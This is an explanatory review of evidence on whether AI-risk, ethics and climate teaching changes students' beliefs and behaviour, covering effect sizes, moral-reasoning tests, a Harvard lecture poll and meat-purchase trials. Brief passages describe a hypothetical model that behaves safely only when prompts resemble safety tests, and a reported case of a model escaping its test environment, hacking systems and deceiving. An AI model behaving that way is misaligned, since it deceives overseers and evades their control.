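# Does Teaching About AI Risk Change What Students Think and Do? Evidence from AI, Ethics and Climate Education

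## What a course can change, and how the change is measured

Teaching about AI risk includes courses, talks and training on how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and what people can do to prevent it. Much of it covers AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Some of it covers existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Alignment matters for existential risk because a highly capable system with the wrong aims may be very hard to correct.

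Two kinds of learner take these courses. General students, including adults in public courses, will not build AI systems for a living. Future practitioners are likely to build, test or govern them.

It is hard to tell whether the teaching works, partly because "works" can mean several things. A student may leave a course knowing more, worrying more, reasoning better or acting differently, and a gain in one does not necessarily bring a gain in another. Few researchers have evaluated AI risk teaching directly, and most of them measured students soon after it ended. Climate education, moral philosophy and professional ethics have longer records, but teachers in those fields also disagree about the aim. *The Ultimate Goal of Ethics Education Should Be More Ethical Behaviors* (Clancy and Gammon, 2021) lists knowledge, sensitivity, awareness, reasoning, judgement and behaviour among the goals that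 engineering educators have proposed, and adds that it is unclear how these outcomes are related.

### Four stages of ethical action

The psychologist James Rest divided ethical action into four stages: noticing an issue, reasoning about it, being motivated to act, and acting. Suppose a student engineer is on a placement at a company about to release a customer-service model. She sees in the logs that the model refuses to reveal account details when a prompt resembles the company's safety tests, but sometimes reveals them in ordinary conversations.

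She has noticed an ethical issue if she sees that the tests may be giving the company false comfort and that customers could be harmed. Another student might read the same logs and see only noise. Next she has to reason about the issue. She reruns the comparison with reworded prompts to rule out a fluke, weighs a delay against the harm of a leak, and concludes that the company should hold the release until someone can explain the difference. Then she needs the motivation to follow through. The launch is on Friday and her manager will write her reference, so she has to care more about the customers than about the reference. Finally, she needs the skills to act. She has to know whom to tell, set out the evidence clearly, and persist when a senior colleague replies that all models do this.

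A course can help at one of these points and leave the others unchanged. *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience* (2026) treats noticing an ethical issue as a precondition for reasoning about it, but separates noticing from both judgement and the intention to act. In *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development*, Pappas and Berne (2026) stress Rest's point that competence at one stage does not guarantee competence at another. They also cite reviews in which measures of moral judgement explained roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance in observed moral behaviour. This is a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.4, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Better reasoning goes with better conduct, but most of the difference between people who act well and people who do not must come from something else. Pappas and Berne look to workplaces for an explanation, where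 junior staff often keep quiet because they have correctly judged that speaking up would hurt them. Clancy and Gammon argue that if skill in reasoning were enough, professional ethicists should behave better than other people, but researchers have repeatedly failed to find that they do.

### Reading an effect size

Researchers who evaluate teaching usually report an effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical student's score lies from the average. If students who took a course average 62 on a test, similar students who did not take it average 58, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is (62 − 58) / 10 = 0.4.

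What Works Clearinghouse's *Reporting*, a training module from the US government service that reviews education research, converts effect sizes into percentile ranks. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.4 would move a student from the 50th percentile of untaught students to the 66th. An effect of this size is worth having, but it would be hard to see in any single person because about a third of untaught students would still outscore the average taught student.

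Dividing by the spread lets a reader compare studies that used different tests, but it does not show how certain a result is. In one study that the Clearinghouse uses as an example, 74 first-grade pupils took a test of hearing the separate sounds in words, and those in a reading programme did better by 0.41 on this scale. With so few pupils, the result was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large more than 5 percent of the time.

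Authors also differ in which spread they divide by to get an effect size. Pappas and Berne taught 84 engineering students to script and rehearse raising a concern. The students' confidence in doing so rose from 4.18 to 5.36 on a seven-point scale, and the published effect size is 0.78. That matches the gain divided by the spread of the students' *changes*. Dividing by the spread of their scores, as in the example above, gives about 1.3. Neither calculation is wrong, but the 0.78 isn't directly comparable with a 0.4 from a study with two groups, because they are different quantities.

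### What a before-and-after survey can miss

Pappas and Berne surveyed one group before and after the course, with no comparison group of similar people who were surveyed at the same times but not taught. They say this design cannot rule out several other explanations for a change in answers. Students mature over a term and learn what a strong answer looks like. They may also give the answers they think their teacher wants, which researchers call a demand effect. This risk is greatest when the evidence is self-report, meaning what people say about their own views or conduct, rather than a record of what they did.

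News coverage also makes it harder to measure the effect of a course on AI risk. If a chatbot scandal is widely reported in the middle of term, even students who never attended a class may finish the term more worried.

Some change happens without any special teaching. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) summarises earlier work with the Defining Issues Test, a written test of moral reasoning. Across a dozen studies, college students' scores rose between their first and last years, with an effect size of about 0.8. Teachers of a four-year ethics programme with no comparison group could easily credit the programme with that gain. *DIT2* also cites a review of more than 50 teaching experiments, in which the effect size was 0.41 for classes that discussed moral dilemmas and 0.09 for comparison groups. The difference, about 0.32, is a fair estimate of what the discussions added.

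Missing students distort results too. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Foundations among Engineering Students in China* (Clancy, 2020) surveyed a required ethics course in Shanghai, collecting 79 surveys at the start of term and 88 at the end. Only 28 students' answers were usable, because some students had joined or left in the first two weeks, some withheld consent, and many filled in the forms incompletely or wrongly. If the missing students are the bored or unconvinced ones, the remaining answers will make the course look better than it was.

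Chance can also look like an effect of the course. In *Vygotskian Business Ethics*, the average score of 29 students on the Defining Issues Test rose from 36.0 to 43.2, but nine students' scores fell. Those nine had started with an average of 46.6, compared with 31.3 for the students whose scores rose. Students who score unusually high on one test tend to score closer to their own average on the next, so the falls do not show that the course harmed the best reasoners. Unusually low scores tend to rise for the same reason.

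A comparison group accounts for much of this, since news, maturity and chance affect both groups. But the groups still have to be similar at the start. In an example from the What Works Clearinghouse, a taught group starts 0.05 ahead and finishes 0.20 ahead, and reviewers would count the effect as 0.15. The subtraction assumes that the initial gap would have stayed the same without the teaching, which the Clearinghouse calls unlikely. Its reviewers reject studies without random assignment if the groups started more than 0.25 apart.

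Self-selection is the distortion that arises when people choose whether to take a course or answer a survey, and it can be present even when the groups start with similar scores. A student who signs up for a course on AI safety has probably read about the subject already and will go on reading about it. A classmate with the same score on the first survey may have no such interest, and the two students' scores would then diverge over the term even without the course.

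Randomisation removes this problem by using a lottery to choose who takes the course first. Interest, politics, prior reading and unmeasured traits then differ between the groups only by chance. Students may still try to please the teacher, and those who drop out may still be missing from the results.

A test at the end of a course doesn't show whether a change lasts. For that, researchers need a follow-up, a measurement weeks, months or years after the teaching ended. *Problem-based learning versus reflective practice on nursing students’ moral sensitivity* includes one at three months. On one part of a questionnaire about noticing moral issues, nursing students taught through problem-based learning had gained 6.8 points when the teaching ended, and students taught through reflective practice had gained 5.8. Three months later, the problem-based group had kept 5.8 points of its gain and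 the reflective group 3.8, so the gap between them had grown from 1 point to 2. The control group's score had barely changed at either time.

Evidence covering whole careers would be better still, but hardly any exists. Clancy and Gammon explain that to collect it, researchers would have to split students at random, give one half no ethics teaching, and track both halves throughout their working lives. This would be extremely expensive, and withholding the teaching would be ethically doubtful.

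### Two tests of moral reasoning

Researchers who want evidence beyond students' own reports often use the Defining Issues Test or its engineering version. Both measure reasoning, the stage of ethical action that psychologists have studied most. The Defining Issues Test is based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that moral thinking develops from self-interest, through respect for rules, towards general principles.

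A student who takes the 1999 version, DIT2, reads five short dilemmas. Francois, Mehrabi Kochenbyoki and colleagues reproduce one of them in *How Good Is Engineering Students' Moral Reasoning?* Mrs Bennett is 62 and dying of colon cancer. She is in terrible pain and asks her doctor for a larger dose of painkiller, knowing that it would probably shorten her life. The student decides what the doctor should do, then rates the importance of 12 issues, such as whether the doctor would be legally responsible for malpractice or whether only God should decide when a life ends. Finally, the student ranks the four issues that matter most.

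Rest and colleagues deliberately wrote the issues as short, cryptic fragments, so that each would seem important to students who already think in the way it reflects and pointless to those who don't. Each issue reflects one of three types of thinking: personal interest, maintaining norms (laws, roles, social order), or "postconventional" thinking, which appeals to principles that could justify or criticise the rules themselves.

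The P score is the share of ranking points that go to postconventional issues, when a student's top four issues earn from four points for first place down to one for fourth. A student who ranks postconventional issues first and third on a dilemma earns 4 + 2 = 6 of the 10 available points. The newer N2 score also credits the student for rating personal-interest issues low. The decision about the painkiller does not count, so two students who reach opposite decisions can have the same score.

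In the trial of DIT2 with 200 people, the average N2 score was 20.5 for ninth-grade pupils, 30.6 for new college students, 40.4 for final-year students and 53.3 for graduate and professional students. Each level was a different group of people, so part of the rise may reflect who goes on to further study. The standard deviation within each college group was about 14 points, so a course with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations would add five or six points, a little over half the gap between new and final-year students.

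*The Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT)* (Borenstein, Drake and colleagues, 2010) applies this format to six dilemmas from science and engineering, again with 12 considerations each. Some of the considerations are nonsense, and a student who ranks too many of those highly is probably not reading. According to Clancy, researchers discard the responses of anyone who has a nonsense score of 11 or more, skips 24 or more ratings, or skips nine or more rankings. When Kerr, Brummel and Daily (2016) gave the test to 60 engineering students, the class disagreed substantially about what to do, and the researchers used that disagreement in the ethics lecture.

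Both tests have gaps that matter for AI teaching. They give the student a dilemma that someone else has already found, so the scores don't measure whether the student would notice one. *Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Science and Engineering (TESSE)*, by Borenstein, Drake and colleagues, describes a separate instrument for that. Neither test measures motivation or action. *About the DIT*, from the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, says only that the thinking a student shows on the test "presumably" guides decisions outside it. Researchers at Princeton have built a newer measure for technology ethics courses, and in 2016 Steele and colleagues reviewed how evaluators assess ethics training.

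Researchers also dispute whether the scores measure skill in moral reasoning or political outlook. Scores on the original Defining Issues Test typically correlate at 0.4 to 0.6 with political attitudes. Rest and colleagues reply that DIT2 scores correlate at 0.51 with people's views on civil liberties even after controlling for political identity and religious belief, so the test must measure something besides politics. That answers the criticism that the test measures only party loyalty, but it does not settle whether postconventional answers are better. *Exploring the Relations between Ethical Reasoning and Moral Intuitions*, which covers 454 first-year engineering students, found that American students with higher scores cared more about harm and fairness and less about loyalty and authority, but it found no such link among the 72 students in China. A course could raise scores by making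 students more liberal, and a reader could not tell this from the scores alone.

### More concern and better judgement

Unlike the two tests, surveys about AI risk usually include a question about how worried respondents are. The answers are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

Changes in belief are easier to evaluate in climate education than in AI risk education. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet, so a student who doubted this before a course and accepts it afterwards has moved closer to the evidence. How much to worry remains partly a question of values. By contrast, experts disagree widely about existential risk from AI. Some researchers put the probability below 1 percent and others above 50 percent, so an evaluator has no agreed figure to compare a student's answer with.

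Suppose a class's average estimate of the risk rises from 5 percent to 20 percent over a term. The students may have understood an argument that was new to them, or they may have had a persuasive, frightened lecturer who never mentioned an objection. The effect size would be the same in both cases. A fall can also be progress, for instance when a student arrives certain of catastrophe within the year and leaves with a lower estimate, able to explain clearly the steps that the argument for catastrophe needs.

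Concern is still useful, mainly for motivation. It might lead the student engineer to speak to her manager, but it would not help her work out whether the pattern in the logs is real. Evaluators can test that kind of judgment separately, with tasks that have better and worse answers even where experts disagree about the overall risk. They can ask students to explain why a model that passes a safety test may still be unsafe, to make the best case against their own view, or to say what new evidence would raise or lower their estimate of the risk. Markers who do not know which students took the course can then grade the answers.

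## Hearing the case for AI risk: effects on what people believe

Most direct evidence on teaching about AI risk concerns what people believe and how much they worry, not how well they judge. The evaluated event most like a lesson was a public lecture at Harvard University in March 2026.

### An hour at Harvard

The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models may be better able to interpret human goals than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions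 for the last 13 minutes.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience anonymously before and after the event. People estimated the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They picked one of seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

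With each range counted as its midpoint, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50 to 70 percent. This looks like a much bigger change because the ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide, so the median could not move by less than that.

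The change was largest among people who said they had known little about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
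| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

It makes sense that an argument most affects people who have not heard it before. The groups also started with similar estimates, so the newcomers did not simply have more room to rise. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People shaken by the talk might have decided in hindsight that they had known very little, which would produce the same pattern. The fall among self-described experts is based on only two people.

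The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls with the same wording, 70 percent of US voters agreed in 2023 and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Only four of the 89 people were undergraduates. The results are therefore weak evidence of how students in a compulsory course would respond.

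The lack of a comparison group matters less over an hour than over a term, because outside news has less time to change people's views. A demand effect is a bigger worry, because anonymous polling reduces the pressure to agree with the speaker but doesn't remove it. About half the audience did not answer both polls, and some of those people may have left unconvinced. Soares had a stake in the result as both speaker and co-author, so an independent repeat would be stronger evidence than a second event by the same pair.

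Newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares read as a sign that they had genuinely updated their beliefs. But we would equally expect people to become more confident after listening to a fluent speaker for an hour. Nobody tested whether the newcomers could explain the argument or state the best objection to it.

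### Experts who read the arguments

A larger test also found experts harder to persuade. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About a tenth replied, for a sample of 111 experts. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a short passage.

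Field assigned the passages at random. One was by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on why AI systems might escape human control. Another came from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a broad warning about new technologies. The third was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, a *WIRED* news article about blocking malicious uses of AI, did not mention extinction and served as a baseline.

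The experts became very slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the frightening scenario was no more effective than the news article. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. Field suggests that experts have settled views of AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and that a short text rarely changes those views.

That may be right, but this was a weak test. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With groups of that size, a comparison between two passages could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is far larger than most teaching produces. The reading also took less than five minutes.

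Field also found that 63 percent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence, or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew such terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

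Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, teaching the concepts should change minds. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through an AI safety fellowship. Their career choice may explain both their knowledge and their concern.

### Arguments, headlines and articles

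Survey experiments reach people who did not choose to attend a talk on extinction. In four polls in 2024, the research group AI Impacts showed about 570 Americans one of eleven short arguments and asked for their estimate of AI risk before and after. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the results as confusing. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and the rest did not change them. One of the eleven was a decoy claiming only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It was among the weakest at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling.

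In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and the result was the opposite, with 21 people lowering their estimates, seven raising them and 12 keeping them the same. At Harvard, estimates rose even though Kestin put objections to the speaker, Soares, throughout. The results may differ because Soares could answer the objections, while those in the poll went unanswered. A teacher who presents both sides may therefore raise or lower students' estimates, depending on whether the objections are answered.

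The way researchers ask about change also matters. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79 percent of people said they had become more concerned after spending about three minutes on educational material about catastrophic AI risks. That is nearly four times the share who raised their estimates in the main AI Impacts poll. The materials differed, but the pilot asked people to report their own change, and it is natural to report more concern after reading a set of warnings.

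Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was extinction, AI's present harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be similar across topics.

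The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result of borderline significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than extinction.

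This is good evidence that individuals can worry about both. But a person can rate every risk as serious, while newspapers, funders and governments have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is more reassuring, reporting that attention to present harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. Courses also have limited hours. An hour on extinction probably won't make students care less about bias, but they won't be learning about bias during that hour.

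Longer texts can shift broader opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 people excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and used a comprehension test to check that they had read them. Readers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively and lost some trust in safety testing. The evidence for both shifts was strong. The answers on testing were about 37 times more probable if views had changed than if they had not, and the answers on societal impact were over 147,000 times more probable. These ratios don't measure how large the shifts were.

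The result on losing control of AI, which is central to the case for existential risk, was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after the reading, which adds noise. They also compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, not with the 718 people who had read neutral articles. They used the neutral articles for a separate test of whether describing AI in human terms changes opinion, and found little or no effect. A text's argument seemed to matter more than its vocabulary.

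In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of messages about AI and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last of six themes. These choices don't show that any message changed people's minds, and several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI. But the ranking suggests that a general audience will find extinction remote unless someone connects it to things they know.

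Describing a real event may make AI risk more believable. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who reacted as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script, which relied on warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second script replaced those warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively, and listeners no longer found catastrophe far-fetched. Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script and did not assign people to scripts at random, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the story.

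### How long a change of mind lasts

Kestin and Soares, Field, Hoes and Gilardi, and Hou and colleagues all measured views immediately and did not follow up later. The best evidence on how such changes fade comes from experiments on other topics, many of which used conversations with an AI model.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked to a chatbot about a political question for about nine minutes. The conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, which gives some support for teaching through discussion rather than handouts. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of their effect remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) asked 2,782 people for their views again five to ten months after a conversation. In the studies with comparable figures, the AI's effect had shrunk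 from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4.

If the 6.4-point rise at Harvard faded at the same rates, it would shrink to about 2.5 points after a month and to less than one by the following winter. This estimate is rough because a lecture on extinction differs from a chat about politics.

Some changes in belief last longer. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines conversations in which a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory that the person believed. An earlier experiment had found the drop in belief almost intact two months after such conversations. In *Just the Facts*, belief dropped more when the chatbot relied more on evidence and reasoned rebuttal, while building rapport or telling stories did not seem to matter. Conspiracy theories are claims about what happened, so a specific fact can settle a specific doubt. Part of the case for AI risk is also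 factual, such as what models have done in tests, but part is a forecast that no fact can settle yet. Changes in students' beliefs may last longer for the factual part.

Changing someone's belief, even lastingly, doesn't necessarily teach them a skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), people came to doubt the false claims they had discussed with an AI, but became no better at judging new ones on their own.

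Effects may also shrink outside the laboratory. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a trial with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The chatbot had little effect on their views. The paper's explanation is that people cannot be forced into a persuasive conversation in ordinary use, so survey experiments overstate the danger of AI persuasion. A class is closer to the survey experiment, since students have agreed to sit and listen, but they return to ordinary life when the course ends.

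### Courses about AI in general

Many more people take courses in AI literacy (the knowledge needed to recognise, use and evaluate AI) than courses on AI risk. Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues (2026), in *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence*, evaluated a free online course that the Open University of Cyprus ran from April to June 2025. Its eight units covered topics such as machine learning, language models, search engines and personalised recommendations. One unit dealt with trustworthy AI, including bias and the European Union's AI Act, but none was about existential risk.

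Of the 343 people who registered, 169 finished. Their scores on a scale of positive attitudes to AI rose from 3.79 to 3.87 out of 5, or about 0.17 standard deviations of the starting scores. They grew more interested in using AI and more excited about it. Negative attitudes barely changed, except that more people agreed that organisations use AI unethically. Self-rated AI literacy rose much more, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but scores on the ethics part of that scale stayed flat.

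There was no comparison group, and the people who finished were keen from the start. About 72 percent had a master's degree. Only 13 of those who dropped out said why, and most of them cited a lack of time.

A smaller American course, described in *We Are AI* (Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues, 2025), had a different result. It consisted of five 90-minute discussion sessions, mainly for librarians and university staff, on how AI works and the ethical problems it raises. Among the 30 people who completed both surveys, average self-rated understanding rose from about 4 out of 10 to about 6. Their feelings about AI, a mixture of concern, curiosity and excitement, stayed much the same.

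So people in Cyprus felt warmer towards AI after a course on it, while readers of the catastrophe articles in the experiment by Hou and colleagues felt colder. The two groups had learned about different things. A literacy course is mostly about applications that exist now, and students practise choosing, using and evaluating them. This presents AI as a tool, which is less alarming once people can use it. A talk on existential risk is about systems that do not exist yet and may not do what people want. These two views of AI are close to the worldviews that Field found among experts, and a course can teach either one without stating it.

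The surveys also measured different beliefs. Kasinidou and colleagues asked whether AI is exciting and useful, while Kestin and Soares asked how likely it is to end in catastrophe. A person can answer yes to the first and "quite likely" to the second. In Cyprus, enthusiasm for AI and suspicion of organisations rose together, so a single scale from "for AI" to "against AI" could not have shown both changes. To compare the two kinds of course, an evaluator needs to ask both sets of questions in each.

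Some AI literacy teaching aims only to help people handle AI better, whether or not they like it more, so its success may be easier to judge. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports randomised tests in which some people read a short warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views. The warning helped them resist.

### What the experts think

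Expert estimates vary too widely to be used to judge students' answers. The largest set comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey had four versions of the question about extinction or similarly bad outcomes. The median answer was 5 percent on three of them and 10 percent on the other.

On the version that Kestin and Soares adapted, a minority of researchers gave very high figures, which raised the average to 16.2 percent, more than three times the median. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of the researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Field cites individual estimates ranging from effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, to 99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

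These numbers are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, though this view about policy can't be converted into a probability. The public has also grown used to the idea that AI could destroy humanity. In a poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), most Americans saw some risk of that outcome.

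The Harvard audience started at about ten times the researchers' median and moved further away from it. That doesn't show that the audience was wrong, since they were asked to assume that nobody intervenes, and the researchers may be wrong. But a teacher should tell students how widely the experts disagree, and this will probably change their answers too. Of the arguments that AI Impacts tried, the one from expert opinion was the worst at raising people's estimates. It included an estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction, and people in the poll had started at an average of 24 percent. One reader of the results suggested that they had simply moved towards the experts' number.

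## One class session on a moral argument: effects on what students buy

A few researchers in moral philosophy and economics have gone beyond surveys and collected receipts for students' meals before and after a lesson on eating meat. Because these trials recorded what students bought, they are the strongest tests of whether teaching changes behavior.

### The first Riverside trial

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, report a trial in four large introductory philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Peter Singer, a philosopher famous for his arguments against eating animals, and Bradford Cokelet expected students to buy less meat, while Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. Schwitzgebel had found that philosophy professors condemn eating meat more often than other professors do, but report eating about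 as much of it. Their disagreement made the team less likely to interpret the data to fit their hopes.

About half the students studied the ethics of eating meat. They read "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism", a ten-page text by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that meat production causes animals great suffering and that enjoying the taste does not justify it. They then discussed the argument for 50 minutes in groups of up to 25, led by teaching assistants who raised objections as well as supporting points. Students could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms, and a third said they watched all of it.

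The other half followed the same routine for charity, reading an essay in which Singer argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when the same money could save a life. This comparison group had also just studied a demanding moral argument, so studying philosophy in general could not explain a fall in meat purchases in the first group alone.

Of the 1,143 students in the analysis, 495 paid for campus food with their ID cards, and the researchers matched these payments to itemised receipts. They focused on purchases of $4.99 or more to exclude most snacks and drinks. Before the classes, 52 percent of these purchases contained meat, both among students who would discuss meat and among those who would discuss charity. Afterwards, the share fell to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group.

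Hardly any students became vegetarian. The researchers went through the receipts of 38 students who bought little meat after the class and found only two clear vegetarians, one of whom had bought no meat beforehand either. Meat purchases fell because many students bought a little less. Some may have swapped a meal for snacks, since the purchases without meat included expensive coffees and crisps. The effect had not faded by the end of the data, which for most students was a few weeks after the class.

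Opinions changed too. About a week later, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. But agreement correlated with the share of purchases containing meat at only −0.13, and a stated plan to choose other food correlated at only −0.22. An evaluator using only a survey would have learned little about which students had changed their diet. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the class may have prompted some students who already thought eating meat was wrong to act on that belief. Others may have found ham less appealing.

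The researchers had planned to rely on a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant, but only a third of students used it, and 10 percent of those in each group bought a meal without meat. This test could have missed a difference of up to about six percentage points. The researchers obtained the receipts later and could not register an analysis of them in advance, so a sceptic could fairly say that only the unplanned test found an effect. Another weakness is that the teaching assistants chose their own topics, and everyone who led a discussion on meat was a vegetarian.

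### Teachers' diets and the film

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a second trial at Riverside, in autumn 2019, that addressed these problems. The researchers registered their main tests in advance and used assistants with a variety of diets, most of whom were not vegetarian. Everyone in three philosophy classes read Rachels and discussed his argument. The comparison group was 226 students outside those classes, chosen because their ID numbers were next to those of the taught students.

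Meat again became less common, falling from 51 to 42 percent of purchases of $4.99 or more, while it rose from 52 to 53 percent in the comparison group. The fall was about eight points whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian.

A teacher's example may have had more effect on what students did in front of classmates. At the end of each discussion, the assistant left the room and students could pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours by drawing a figure on a shared form. Across this trial and four earlier classes, 39 percent of students pledged when the assistant had said they were vegetarian, and 22 percent when the assistant had said they were not. Other students probably influenced pledging too. Pledge rates in the main trial ranged from 5 to 79 percent across groups, and in one group a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage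 others.

To test the film, the researchers showed it at the start of about half the discussions.

| Measure | With the film | Without the film |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, before and after | 35% → 51% | 37% → 56% |
| Pledged to avoid it for 24 hours | 36% | 41% |
| All purchases containing meat, before and after | 30% → 21% | 30% → 25% |
| Purchases of $4.99 or more containing meat, before and after | 51% → 37% | 50% → 47% |

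The film made no detectable difference to opinions or pledges, but the evidence from receipts is less clear. In the classes without the film, the three-point fall in larger purchases could easily have been chance, and the five-point fall in all purchases was only just statistically significant. Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that the class can change what students buy without the film. They may be right, but the film could also have caused most of the fall in full meals.

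The trial was too small to settle this. The researchers had expected to trace purchases for about 240 students but could do so for only 113 of the 730, 56 with the film and 57 without. This gave them only about a 51 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first trial. The pandemic then closed the campus dining centres and ended their plan for a follow-up of a year or more.

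### Three years after one talk

A trial in Los Angeles followed students for longer. Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, studied 213 students at Occidental College. They randomly assigned ten economics classes to hear either a 50-minute talk about meat or one about economic inequality.

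The talk differed from a philosophy discussion. It spent about 25 minutes on meat's contribution to climate change and 20 on health, because many students in a pilot believed plant protein was inferior. Students played a game in which they picked the food with the lower carbon footprint, and they took home a list of plant-based meals in the college dining halls. The speaker ended by asking them to eat less meat.

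Dining records covered more than 103,000 meals over the three years. The chance that a meal contained meat fell by 5.6 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (UCLA Center for Health Policy Research, 2023) reports no sign of a reversal. The effect lasted much longer than in the AI persuasion experiments, where most of the change in people's views had disappeared within a year.

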